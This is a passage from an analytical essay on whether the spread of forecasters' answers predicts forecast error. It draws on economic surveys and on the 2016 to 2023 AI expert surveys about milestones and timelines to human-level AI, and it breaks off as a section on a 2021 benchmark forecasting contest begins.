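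*Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage* (Glas, 2020) uses the same survey up to 2018 and also finds that, for the panel as a whole, disagreement is generally a poor proxy for uncertainty. The strength of the link depends on the economic variable, the forecast horizon, the statistic used for the spread, and whether the spread is calculated from point forecasts or from the means of the density forecasts. The link was weaker in each of the two subperiods, before the Great Recession and after its start, than over the whole period, which suggests that much of it came from the contrast between calm and turbulent times. Glas also finds that disagreement is more closely related to expected swings in financial markets, while stated uncertainty is more closely related to uncertainty about policy.

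A Bank of England survey shows a similar pattern. According to Rich and Tracy, Boero, Smith and Wallis found a strong correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty only after they added data from the financial crisis, and most of that correlation came from the start of the crisis. They concluded that only large changes in disagreement are informative.

### Building a forecast range from the spread

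Krueger and Nolte tested disagreement directly against outcomes. They used the US survey's point forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment and the interest rate on three-month government bonds, from the current quarter to one year ahead.

Krueger and Nolte put a bell curve of the same width around each person's forecast and pooled the curves. The variance of the pooled curve is the variance among that round's forecasts, which measures disagreement, plus the variance of the common curve. They chose the common width that would have worked best over the previous 40 quarters. Changes in disagreement then make the forecast range wider or narrower from one quarter to the next.

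The amount that had to be added to disagreement to get the total variance differed greatly between forecasts. In early 2011, disagreement made up about 98% of the total for the current quarter's interest rate, but only 36% for inflation a year ahead.

For comparison, they used a curve centred on the same mean forecast, with a width based only on the previous 40 quarters and not on current disagreement. They scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, a penalty that is small when a forecast puts a lot of probability close to the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the penalty equals the absolute error. The table shows how much the average penalty fell when the forecast used the spread. The results cover 121 quarters up to mid-2013, or 75 for the interest rate.

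| Variable | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead | 3 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Unemployment | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Inflation | 2% | 1% | −1% | 0% | −2% |
| Interest rate | 14% | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Even perfect knowledge of uncertainty would not improve this score by much, because most of the penalty comes from unavoidable errors. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in half of all quarters and 2 in the other half. Someone who always knew which kind of quarter was coming would have a penalty only about 3% lower than someone who always used the best single width. By that standard, a gain of 3% means that the spread of growth forecasts contained a fair amount of information about the size of later errors. A version of the method that gave both forecasts the same symmetrical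 shape improved the growth scores by 2 to 4%, so the gains came from the changing width.

For growth a year ahead, the 80% intervals that used the spread were shorter on average than the benchmark's (6.4 points versus 7.3), and their coverage was closer to the intended 80% (83% versus 87%). Bands based on disagreement alone had been far too narrow in Giordani and Söderlind's test, and the added width corrects this.

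The spread did worst for inflation a year ahead, the only case in which the benchmark was significantly better. Krueger and Nolte point out that earlier research concentrated on inflation, which made disagreement look less useful than it is for other quantities. For interest rates, the benefit was large for the current quarter but disappeared by the one-year horizon. This fits the idea that disagreement works best before shared surprises have built up, though the growth results do not show the same decline.

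The constructed ranges also scored better than the forecasters' own. In 23 forecasts of the current year's average, each made in the year's last quarter, the penalty was 46% lower for growth and 23% lower for inflation than with the forecasters' stated probabilities. The stated ranges were generally wider, although most of the year's data were already available. *Are Macroeconomic Density Forecasts Informative?* finds that the US survey's density forecasts were no better than ones that assumed the average uncertainty of the past, even at the shortest horizons. This is another reason not to judge disagreement against stated uncertainty as if it were the truth.

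Knüppel and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and Linear Pools of Density Forecasts*, derive conditions under which disagreement does not predict the true uncertainty at all. They also show that if individual stated variances are right on average, the pooled range is already too wide, and adding disagreement widens it further. Krueger and Nolte avoid this problem by choosing the common width with disagreement already included.

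*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) sorts American quarters from 1994 to early 2025 by the spread of growth projections. Public measures of uncertainty were higher when the spread was wide, but the spread did not indicate whether growth would beat the consensus or fall short of it.

### The inflation surge of 2021

Krueger and Nolte's data end before the largest inflation surprise in decades. Gourio and Sarma find in *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic* that the average forecast errors of American households, professional forecasters and central bank officials were about three times as large in 2020–24 as before the pandemic.

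The spread gave little warning of this. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports the monthly forecasts of US inflation in 2021 from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. The spread in the table is the gap between the average of the ten highest forecasts and the average of the ten lowest.

| Month in 2021 | Consensus | Spread | Distance from December's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
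| January | 2.0% | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| March | 2.4% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| May | 2.7% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| June | 3.3% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| August | 4.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| October | 4.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| December | 4.6% | 0.2 | – |

The last column uses December's consensus forecast, 4.6%, in place of the outcome. Stevanović compares the forecasts with 6.93%, the average of the annualised monthly inflation rates, but this probably overstates their error. Most of the year's data had been published by December, so forecasters who agreed on 4.6% were almost certainly using a different definition of the annual rate.

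Even on the more lenient measure, the January consensus was too low by more than three times the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts. The spread doubled only in June, after prices had begun to jump, and by then the error had halved. The interquartile range in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters also grew, from 1.4 points in the first quarter to 2.3 in the third, then fell to 1.3.

Stevanović attributes the error mainly to forecasters' reliance on data that came largely from decades of low and stable inflation. A simple statistical model followed the surge much more closely when estimated on data from 1973 to 1980. The right historical parallel is easier to pick in hindsight, but Stevanović argues that supply problems and rising commodity prices already made the 1970s a relevant comparison in December 2020. Households old enough to remember that decade made more accurate forecasts.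 In February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected 4% inflation over the next year, compared with 3% for the median respondent under 40. Forecasters who all learn from the same calm period can therefore agree closely even when their shared forecast is wrong.

Old information can produce false agreement in another way. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which people forecast from observations of different ages. As everyone's information gets older, their forecasts move towards the long-run average, so disagreement falls even though each person's uncertainty rises.

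Long horizons can have a similar effect. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) compares inflation forecasts based on the US survey with those of a statistical model. The two differed sharply in late 2008 and spring 2020, but even then their one-year-ahead forecasts were close.

Forecasters' stated uncertainty also rose during the surge, but mostly once they expected high inflation. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) studies 110 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey up to mid-2026. When the consensus forecast for the coming year was below the bank's 2% target, the average stated variance did not depend on how far below it was. Above the target, the variance rose by 0.86 squared percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected inflation. So asking forecasters for ranges would not have given early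 warning either.

### Comparing different quantities

*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that readers of AI surveys need. It tests a panel of AI models that forecast price changes, and sorts 928 outcomes by how much the models disagreed. The average error was 10.3 percentage points for the 25% of outcomes with the least disagreement and 21.1 points for the 25% with the most.

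Disagreement was therefore a good guide to the size of the error. But the models disagreed more about prices that then moved further, so a forecast of no change had nearly the same pattern, with average errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points. Agreement among the models did not mean they were especially good at predicting those prices. Price volatility also rose from 14.3 to 30.0 points between the two groups, so someone who already knew which prices were volatile might have learned little from the disagreement.

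This is still useful to a reader with no other information. It also shows why a test across questions needs a simple baseline, such as a forecast of no change or of a continued trend. Without one, a correlation between spread and error may arise only because some quantities move more than others.

### What carries over to other fields

In economics, the spread helped most in predicting the error when forecasters could learn from a long record how much to add to it, when the horizon was short, and when disagreement changed a lot. It helped least when the whole panel was surprised by something unlike its recent experience. An AI survey that looks several years ahead and has no earlier rounds to learn from is closer to the conditions in which the spread failed. Comparing the spread across questions within the survey is more promising, because the differences in volatility between test scores,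 investment and revenue may be much larger than the changes in euro area inflation's volatility from one quarter to the next.

Testing whether the spread predicts the error also takes many outcomes. Suppose the spread always equals the true standard deviation, which is 1 in half of the cases and 2 in the rest, as in the earlier example. The correlation between the spread and the absolute error would still be only about 0.39, because many uncertain forecasts turn out close by luck. A study would need roughly 50 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 190.

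Repeating a survey is a slow way to collect independent outcomes. One-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so Rich and Tracy's 64 rounds cover only about 16 separate years. Krueger and Nolte needed ten years of results to set the width of their ranges and then, for most variables, another thirty to score them. Asking many questions in one round is faster, but only if a single surprise does not determine most of the outcomes.

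## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers: milestones that have come due

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the few AI surveys old enough for this kind of test. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it with three academic colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016.

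The survey's question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people got most of the attention. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, which we can now check. They included games such as poker, StarCraft and Angry Birds, language tasks (translating, transcribing speech, writing a school essay), mathematics, programming, producing songs and novels, and physical tasks such as folding laundry. Each researcher saw four milestones chosen at random, so each milestone got between 24 and 52 answers.

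AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording of the questions. Respondents had to say when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. One group gave the number of years until the chance of the task being feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other group gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and its answers often implied later dates.

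The answers varied a lot, and the researchers don't seem to have known it. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive.

### Levermore's scoring

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore judged which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could complete it within a year, so he compared his verdicts with the researchers' predictions for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the group that gave dates, and took the median answer for each milestone.

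He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The survey gave only three points on each probability curve, so Levermore rounded down to the last one that had passed. For translation, the median researcher expected a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after seven, which he counted as 10%. The rounding put 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. By his verdicts, AI had reached six of the 24, three of the seven, and poker. That reproduces his score:

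$$\frac{6(0.81)+18(0.01)+7(0.25)+1(0.01)}{32}=0.21 .$$

Ten milestones had therefore been met. From a rough reading of the medians without this rounding, Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He also calculated that the score would have been 0.26 (0.27 in the body of his article) if they had forecast every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had forecast every milestone to come sooner by the same factor. He concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

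The researchers did well on the overall pace of progress, but their score of about 0.21 is weak evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave every milestone a 31% chance, would have scored about the same. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones and got a worse score, 0.31, but he did this only once. With the rounded probabilities, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage over chance was smaller than his comparison suggests.

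Levermore cautions that the rounding penalises the researchers unfairly, that labs may have reached milestones without saying so, and that accuracy over six years may not extend to forecasts about 2060. He also calls his verdicts somewhat subjective and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met.

### Disputed verdicts

Readers persuaded Levermore to change two verdicts within days. He changed StarCraft from met to not met because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten nearly all human players but had not clearly beaten the very best. He changed explaining a computer's game moves from not met to met after ChatGPT explained moves well. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because the second milestone, which had a 10% forecast, now counted as met. The StarCraft change had no effect because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

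Several other verdicts remained in dispute:

- **Python code.** The task was to write a sorting program given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Critics said that language models had seen many such programs in training. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task.
- **Transcription.** Levermore counted this as met because the survey asked for the level of a typical person, while a critic thought that software still fell short in noisy places.
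- **Translation.** He counted this as not met, largely because three bilingual friends thought they were better than the software. One reader's quick tests of ChatGPT pointed the other way.
- **School essays.** He found no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks. If he had counted this milestone as met, the score would have risen to 0.24.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list by the year AI reached each milestone. His verdicts match Levermore's except on the school essay, which he counts as met in 2023, the median date. He found that six milestones came before the median date and six came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds had missed the date by which the researchers were 90% sure of success. Alexander was impressed until he saw the 2022 repeat of the survey, in which a new panel predicted that AI would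 take several more years to reach milestones it had already reached.

### Spread and error on twelve milestones

Neither Levermore nor Alexander compared the errors with the disagreement between researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the quartiles of the individual answers for 20 of the 32 milestones, which makes the comparison possible. The table shows nine milestones with an arrival date and three that were overdue in early 2023. Each forecast is the year by which a researcher thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the spread is the interquartile range of these years. Most arrival dates come from Alexander, and the Atari date comes from Zhang and colleagues.

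| Milestone | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Spread (years) | Reached | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2018–2021 | 3 | 2019 | 0 |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2020.5 | 2019–2022.5 | 3.3 | 2021 | 0.5 late |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2018–2022.5 | 4.5 | not by early 2023 | at least 3 late |
| Win at StarCraft (disputed) | 2021 | 2020–2024.5 | 4.5 | not by early 2023 | at least 2 late |
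| Transcribe speech (disputed) | 2026 | 2021–2026 | 5 | 2022 | 4 early |
| Write a school essay (disputed) | 2023 | 2020–2026 | 6 | 2023 | 0 |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2019–2025 | 6.2 | not by early 2023 | at least 1.5 late |
| Win at all Atari games (disputed) | 2026 | 2021–2030 | 9.2 | 2020 | 6 early |
| Write simple Python code (disputed) | 2026 | 2021–2031 | 10 | 2021 | 5 early |
| Explain game moves (disputed) | 2026 | 2019–2036 | 17 | 2022 | 4 early |
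| Prove publishable theorems (disputed) | 2066 | 2036–2066 | 30 | 2026 | 40 early |
| Match the best at the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027–2081 | 53.8 | 2025 | 26 early |

The two mathematics milestones matter most for the result. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. The best human score was 90. By 2026 AI systems were also proving new theorems good enough for top journals. The theorem milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and to do all this routinely, so a strict judge might choose a later date. But even if that date were 2036, it would be 30 years earlier than forecast.

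The more disputed milestones tended to have larger forecast errors in years. The rank correlation between spread and error is about 0.8, where 1 would mean both rank the milestones in the same order. The correlation is about the same for the nine dated milestones alone as for all twelve, with the overdue ones assigned their minimum errors.

Across the nine dated milestones, the error correlates more strongly with the number of years the median researcher expected to wait (a rank correlation of 0.93) than with the spread (0.82). A milestone expected in three years can't arrive more than three years early, and people who all expect it soon can't disagree by decades. Both the spread and the error therefore grow with the distance of the forecast, and they would be correlated even if disagreement contained no further information about uncertainty.

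Most of this effect disappears if we divide the upper quartile of the waiting times by the lower one, and measure the error as the factor by which the median wait was wrong. The rank correlation then falls to about 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine milestones. For explaining game moves, the middle half of the answers ran from 3 to 20 years, the widest relative spread of the nine, but the median was off by a factor of only 1.7. For theorems, the middle half ran from 20 to 50 years, and the median was off by a factor of five. Poker and school essays had exactly the same relative spread as theorems, but their medians were right.

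The forecasts' spread was about right for most milestones. Six of the nine arrival dates fell within the middle half of the forecasts, counting Python, which was right at the edge. We would expect four or five if arrival dates were distributed like the forecasts. The other three milestones all arrived earlier than the middle half.

Pooled forecasts offer another way to check whether a measure of uncertainty should include disagreement. Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers from both groups of respondents by two methods. The first averages everyone's probability curves, as Grace and colleagues had done, so the pooled range includes disagreement. The second takes the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve, so its range is closer to a typical researcher's own. The 50% range contained the arrival date for seven of the nine milestones under the first method and only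 one under the second. But the second method also moved the central dates, putting the Atari milestone in late 2033 instead of 2025, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference.

### Early arrivals and the bias they create

Six of the nine dated milestones came early, and only one came late, by half a year. But this count favors early arrivals, because a milestone's error can be calculated only after it arrives. Writing a best-selling novel, for example, has a median date of 2046, so it could be counted by 2026 only if it came at least 20 years early. The count therefore doesn't show that researchers are too cautious about AI.

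Suppose researchers forecast 100 unrelated milestones, giving each a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30, and these probabilities are exactly right. After 10 years, about ten milestones will have arrived, all at least 20 years before their median date. Someone who scored only those ten would wrongly conclude that the forecasters were far too pessimistic.

The same selection partly explains the correlation of 0.8 between disagreement and error. Milestones with distant forecast dates have wide spreads, so the widely disputed ones enter the table only when their errors are very large. The novel milestone had a spread of 37.5 years. If it is reached near its median date, it will combine wide disagreement with a small error and weaken the correlation, but it can't be counted until then.

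The solution is to judge every milestone at the same deadline, including those AI hasn't reached. Levermore's Brier score and a count by Zhang and colleagues both do this. Based on their pooled curves, the 2016 respondents expected AI to reach about 3.9 milestones by the start of 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Zhang and colleagues counted two, poker and the Atari games. That result fits the forecast, but it would also fit many worse forecasts.

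The count also depends heavily on who judges. Zhang and colleagues accept the Atari milestone because DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 2020. Levermore and Alexander reject it, perhaps because that benchmark covers 57 games and the milestone requires all Atari games. Alexander dates image grouping and Python code to 2021, but Zhang and colleagues count neither. Poker is the only milestone on Zhang and colleagues' list that all three accept as reached by the end of 2021. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Angry Birds may already have been feasible and that no large lab had bothered to try it, which would make it a success under the survey's definition.

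The questions about probabilities have fixed deadlines, and the first, ten years, passed in mid-2026. Answers about the Putnam contest were very different in this form. The 27 researchers who answered gave a median chance of 5% that AI would succeed within ten years, and the middle half of their answers ran only from 1% to 10%. That was the narrowest range for any of the 20 milestones, but AI succeeded. For theorems, the median was also 5%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 3% to 20%.

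Respondents who gave dates disagreed more about the Putnam contest than about any other milestone, while those who gave probabilities disagreed about it least. These answers are compatible, because someone who expects success in 30 years and someone who expects it in 80 can both say that it is very unlikely within ten. Probabilities close to zero also leave little room for disagreement. But a reader who took the spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two halves of the survey.

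### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues repeated many of the questions three years later. They contacted the 2,652 authors who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 responded, mostly in September and October 2019. After exclusions, the forecasts came from 296 of them. They reused 18 of the old milestones and added four. To make the answers easier to check, they asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This should push dates later, because a lab also has to decide to do the task.

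The forecasts generally moved closer, and did so for 13 of the 18 milestones under the main pooling method. The next table compares the two surveys on seven milestones that have arrival dates and were worded similarly in both. All forecasts come from respondents who gave dates, and the 2019 forecasts count from 2020 because that survey took place late in the year.

| Milestone | Spread in 2016 | Error in 2016 | Spread in 2019 | Error in 2019 |
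|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects | 3.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Transcribe speech | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Win at all Atari games | 9.2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Explain game moves | 17 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 30 | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Match the best at the Putnam contest | 53.8 | 26 | 41.5 | 7.5 |

Comparing each milestone with itself across the surveys keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from affecting the result. If disagreement tracked error, the spread of forecasts and their error would have risen or fallen together. They did for four milestones and moved in opposite directions for three, about what we would expect from chance. For theorems, the spread grew by a third while the error fell by almost two thirds. For the Putnam milestone, both fell, the error by about 70% and the spread by only 23%.

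The forecasts for the Atari milestone are a clear case of shared error. In the 2019 survey, 21 researchers gave dates for it, and the middle half of their answers ran from two to five years. None expected a 50% chance of success in less than two years, or a 10% chance in less than one. Zhang and colleagues judged that DeepMind reached the milestone about six months after most of the answers came in.

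## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: spread that comes from the question

AI Impacts repeated the researcher survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Its best-known questions are about when human-level AI will arrive, which isn't known yet, so the forecasts' errors can't be calculated. But the surveys worded nearly the same question differently for different people, so the results can show what makes up a wide spread of dates.

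*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 researchers took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then. It went to people who had published at six leading venues, up from two in 2022, and about 15% of them responded. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that almost all the 2022 questions were identical to those of 2016, which makes the two years comparable.

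### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. They were decades apart in all three surveys. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

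| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions got different answers. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work, or of actual adoption, only when they read about occupations. Differences in expertise can't explain the gap, because the questions were assigned at random.

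Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give both the task date and the occupation date, so most readers never see the gap between them. When Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the survey answers for AI Impacts in 2024, he looked at 20 articles that cited it. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the task date and one gave both.

### Dates and probabilities

The form of the question matters too. As in 2016, half of the respondents gave dates and the other half gave probabilities. These are the answers to the 2023 task question, from AI Impacts:

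| What respondents had to give | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The median answer put even odds 20 years away among people who gave dates and 40 years away among people who gave probabilities. The two groups' combined forecasts also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between the two groups' forecasts, which would have given dates of about 2040 and 2057.

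### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points to get that person's probability for every year. They then average these probabilities across respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Because the average curve combines everyone's forecasts, its width includes disagreement between respondents as well as each person's own uncertainty.

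Adamczewski tested how much these steps affect the result and found that the shape of the individual curves hardly matters. The combined forecast barely changed when he instead used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, even though more than 15% of the gamma fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

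The type of average matters more, but mainly for the range around the 50% dates. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean narrows that range and gives very similar 50% dates for each question. With the mean, the occupation forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. A minority of respondents expected full automation in the very distant future or never, and their near-zero probabilities keep the mean low for centuries. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

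He also recommends treating tasks and occupations as one question, which changes the forecast much more. His combined forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one most articles quote, and nearly all of that difference comes from including the occupation answers.

The published graphs also have a 95% band around the average, which shows how much the average might have changed if a different sample of researchers had answered. The band is easy to mistake for a range of likely dates, but it shrinks as the sample grows, even if the answers are as far apart as before. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". According to AI Impacts, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. For 2048, with both questions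 combined, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. Neither band shows how far the average may be from the truth, because an error that all researchers share would appear in every sample.

### How much of the spread comes from wording

The law of total variance gives a rough answer, this time applied to groups of people who saw different wordings. Among researchers who gave dates, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years for tasks and from 20 to 200 years for occupations. The medians were 20 and 70 years. Because the answers differ by multiples, logarithms are the natural scale. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, their variance is about 0.90 within the task group and 1.23 within the occupation group, an average of 1.07. With the two groups weighted equally, the share of the total variance that comes from the choice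 of question is

$$\frac{(\ln 70-\ln 20)^2/4}{(\ln 70-\ln 20)^2/4+1.07}=\frac{0.39}{0.39+1.07}\approx 0.27 .$$

The same calculation for dates against probabilities, with a factor of two between the groups and an equal spread within each, gives about 12%. Wording can therefore move the headline date by decades and still leave most of the spread unexplained. Researchers who read the same words differed by a factor of seven (7 years against 50), even after excluding the most extreme 30%. This fits Sarma and colleagues' conclusion that vague definitions cause some but not all of the disagreement about AGI. But readers can interpret the same words differently, so the share due to vagueness is probably larger than these figures.

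On the task question, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. If we treat these as one person's 80% interval, the variance from stated uncertainty is about 0.81 on the logarithmic scale. The variance from disagreement is 0.90, so disagreement would make up roughly half of the pooled variance.

### The 13-year shift

The task date moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the six years before that, it had moved by one year. The occupation date moved by 48 years over the same fourteen months.

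The shift was too large to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues compared the researchers who gave dates in each year, excluding the most extreme answers, and found that the average wait for a 50% chance on the task question had shrunk by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). Researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date as those from the four new venues, so the wider choice of venues doesn't explain the shift either.

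The 13-year shift was small compared with the spread of answers, but large for a change within fourteen months. In 2023 the middle 70% of dates ran from 7 to 50 years away, a range more than three times the size of the shift, and the 2022 answers were widely scattered too. A reader who took the 2022 spread as a measure of uncertainty would have had no reason to treat 2060 as firm. But fourteen months should resolve only part of that uncertainty. If forecasters use evidence well, the variances of all their future revisions add up to the variance of the final error. The 2023 spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 years. If news had arrived evenly over the 38 years from 2022 to 2060, a typical revision in fourteen months would have been just under four years, less than a third of the actual shift.

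This calculation is crude, because news about AI comes in bursts. Still, either the researchers faced more uncertainty than their spread implied, or an unusual amount of news arrived at once, or they had been slow to react to earlier progress. We can't tell which from the spread, and we couldn't have used it to predict when the change would come or in which direction. The 2016 answers were also far apart, but they barely changed over the next six years.

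AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not published them on its blog by mid-April 2026. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Noise or different models of the world

The spread that remains within a single wording could be mostly noise. The median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey, and only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 2,752 people who answered the timing questions in 2023, 206 gave at least one impossible answer, in which a milestone was less likely to have been reached by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues left those answers out, but careless answers that are logically possible remain in the data. Adamczewski notes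 that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

Researchers may instead have different models of the world. Some may think that larger versions of current systems will be enough, while others expect to need discoveries that could take generations. Forecasters who write their models down also reach very different dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review of such models whose median dates ranged from 2052 to after 3000, though some forecast AGI and others AI that transforms the economy.

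If the spread is independent noise, it cancels in the average, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how wrong the consensus is. But if experts disagree because they hold rival models of AI progress, a wide spread would be a reason to worry, because the consensus may lie between several possible futures and be far from the one that happens.

Some differences are too consistent to be pure noise. In all three surveys, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. But people from different regions might read the question differently, and 11 years is small compared with the full spread. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the dates, so experience does not explain most of the spread.

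In the 2023 survey, the waits for tasks and for occupations both shrank by a little over a third, although different people answered the two questions. Among the 32 narrower tasks, seven moved significantly closer, and five of these involve language, such as writing a best-seller and transcribing speech. The forecast for truck drivers hardly moved. So the averages reflected news about AI, despite the effects of wording. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because an average can be informative even when each answer is very noisy. The match between tasks and occupations may also be luck, since their waits had moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022.

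AI Impacts describes opinion on occupations as extremely polarised, because many of the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were close to 0% and many others were close to 100%. This pattern could arise without two rival camps. If each researcher were certain of a particular date, every probability for 2100 would be 0% or 100%, even if the dates were spread smoothly around a single peak.

The most direct test would be to ask the same people again after a few weeks. Noise would change and real views would mostly stay the same, so the correlation between people's first and second answers would estimate how much of the spread is stable. Zhang and colleagues came close in 2019, when they recontacted some of the 2016 respondents. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of their team explains that these people got exactly the same question. The group's combined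 date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in such a small group. But a combined date can stay the same while individual answers change, so it can't replace the correlation. Three years is also long enough for people to change their minds for good reasons.

Another test would use the four narrower milestones that each respondent also dated. A researcher with a coherent view of fast progress should expect most of them early, along with human-level AI. A correlation between the dates would not be conclusive, since some people may write larger numbers than others. A more specific pattern would be better evidence, such as early dates for human-level AI going with early dates for automating machine learning research but not for folding laundry. Grace and colleagues don't report such correlations, but they published the anonymised answers,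 so other researchers could calculate them.

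## The benchmark contest of 2021 to 2023: narrow forecasts, large misses

A question about a test score leaves much less room for interpretation than one about "every task". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions, so we can compare each outcome with a range as well as a central value.

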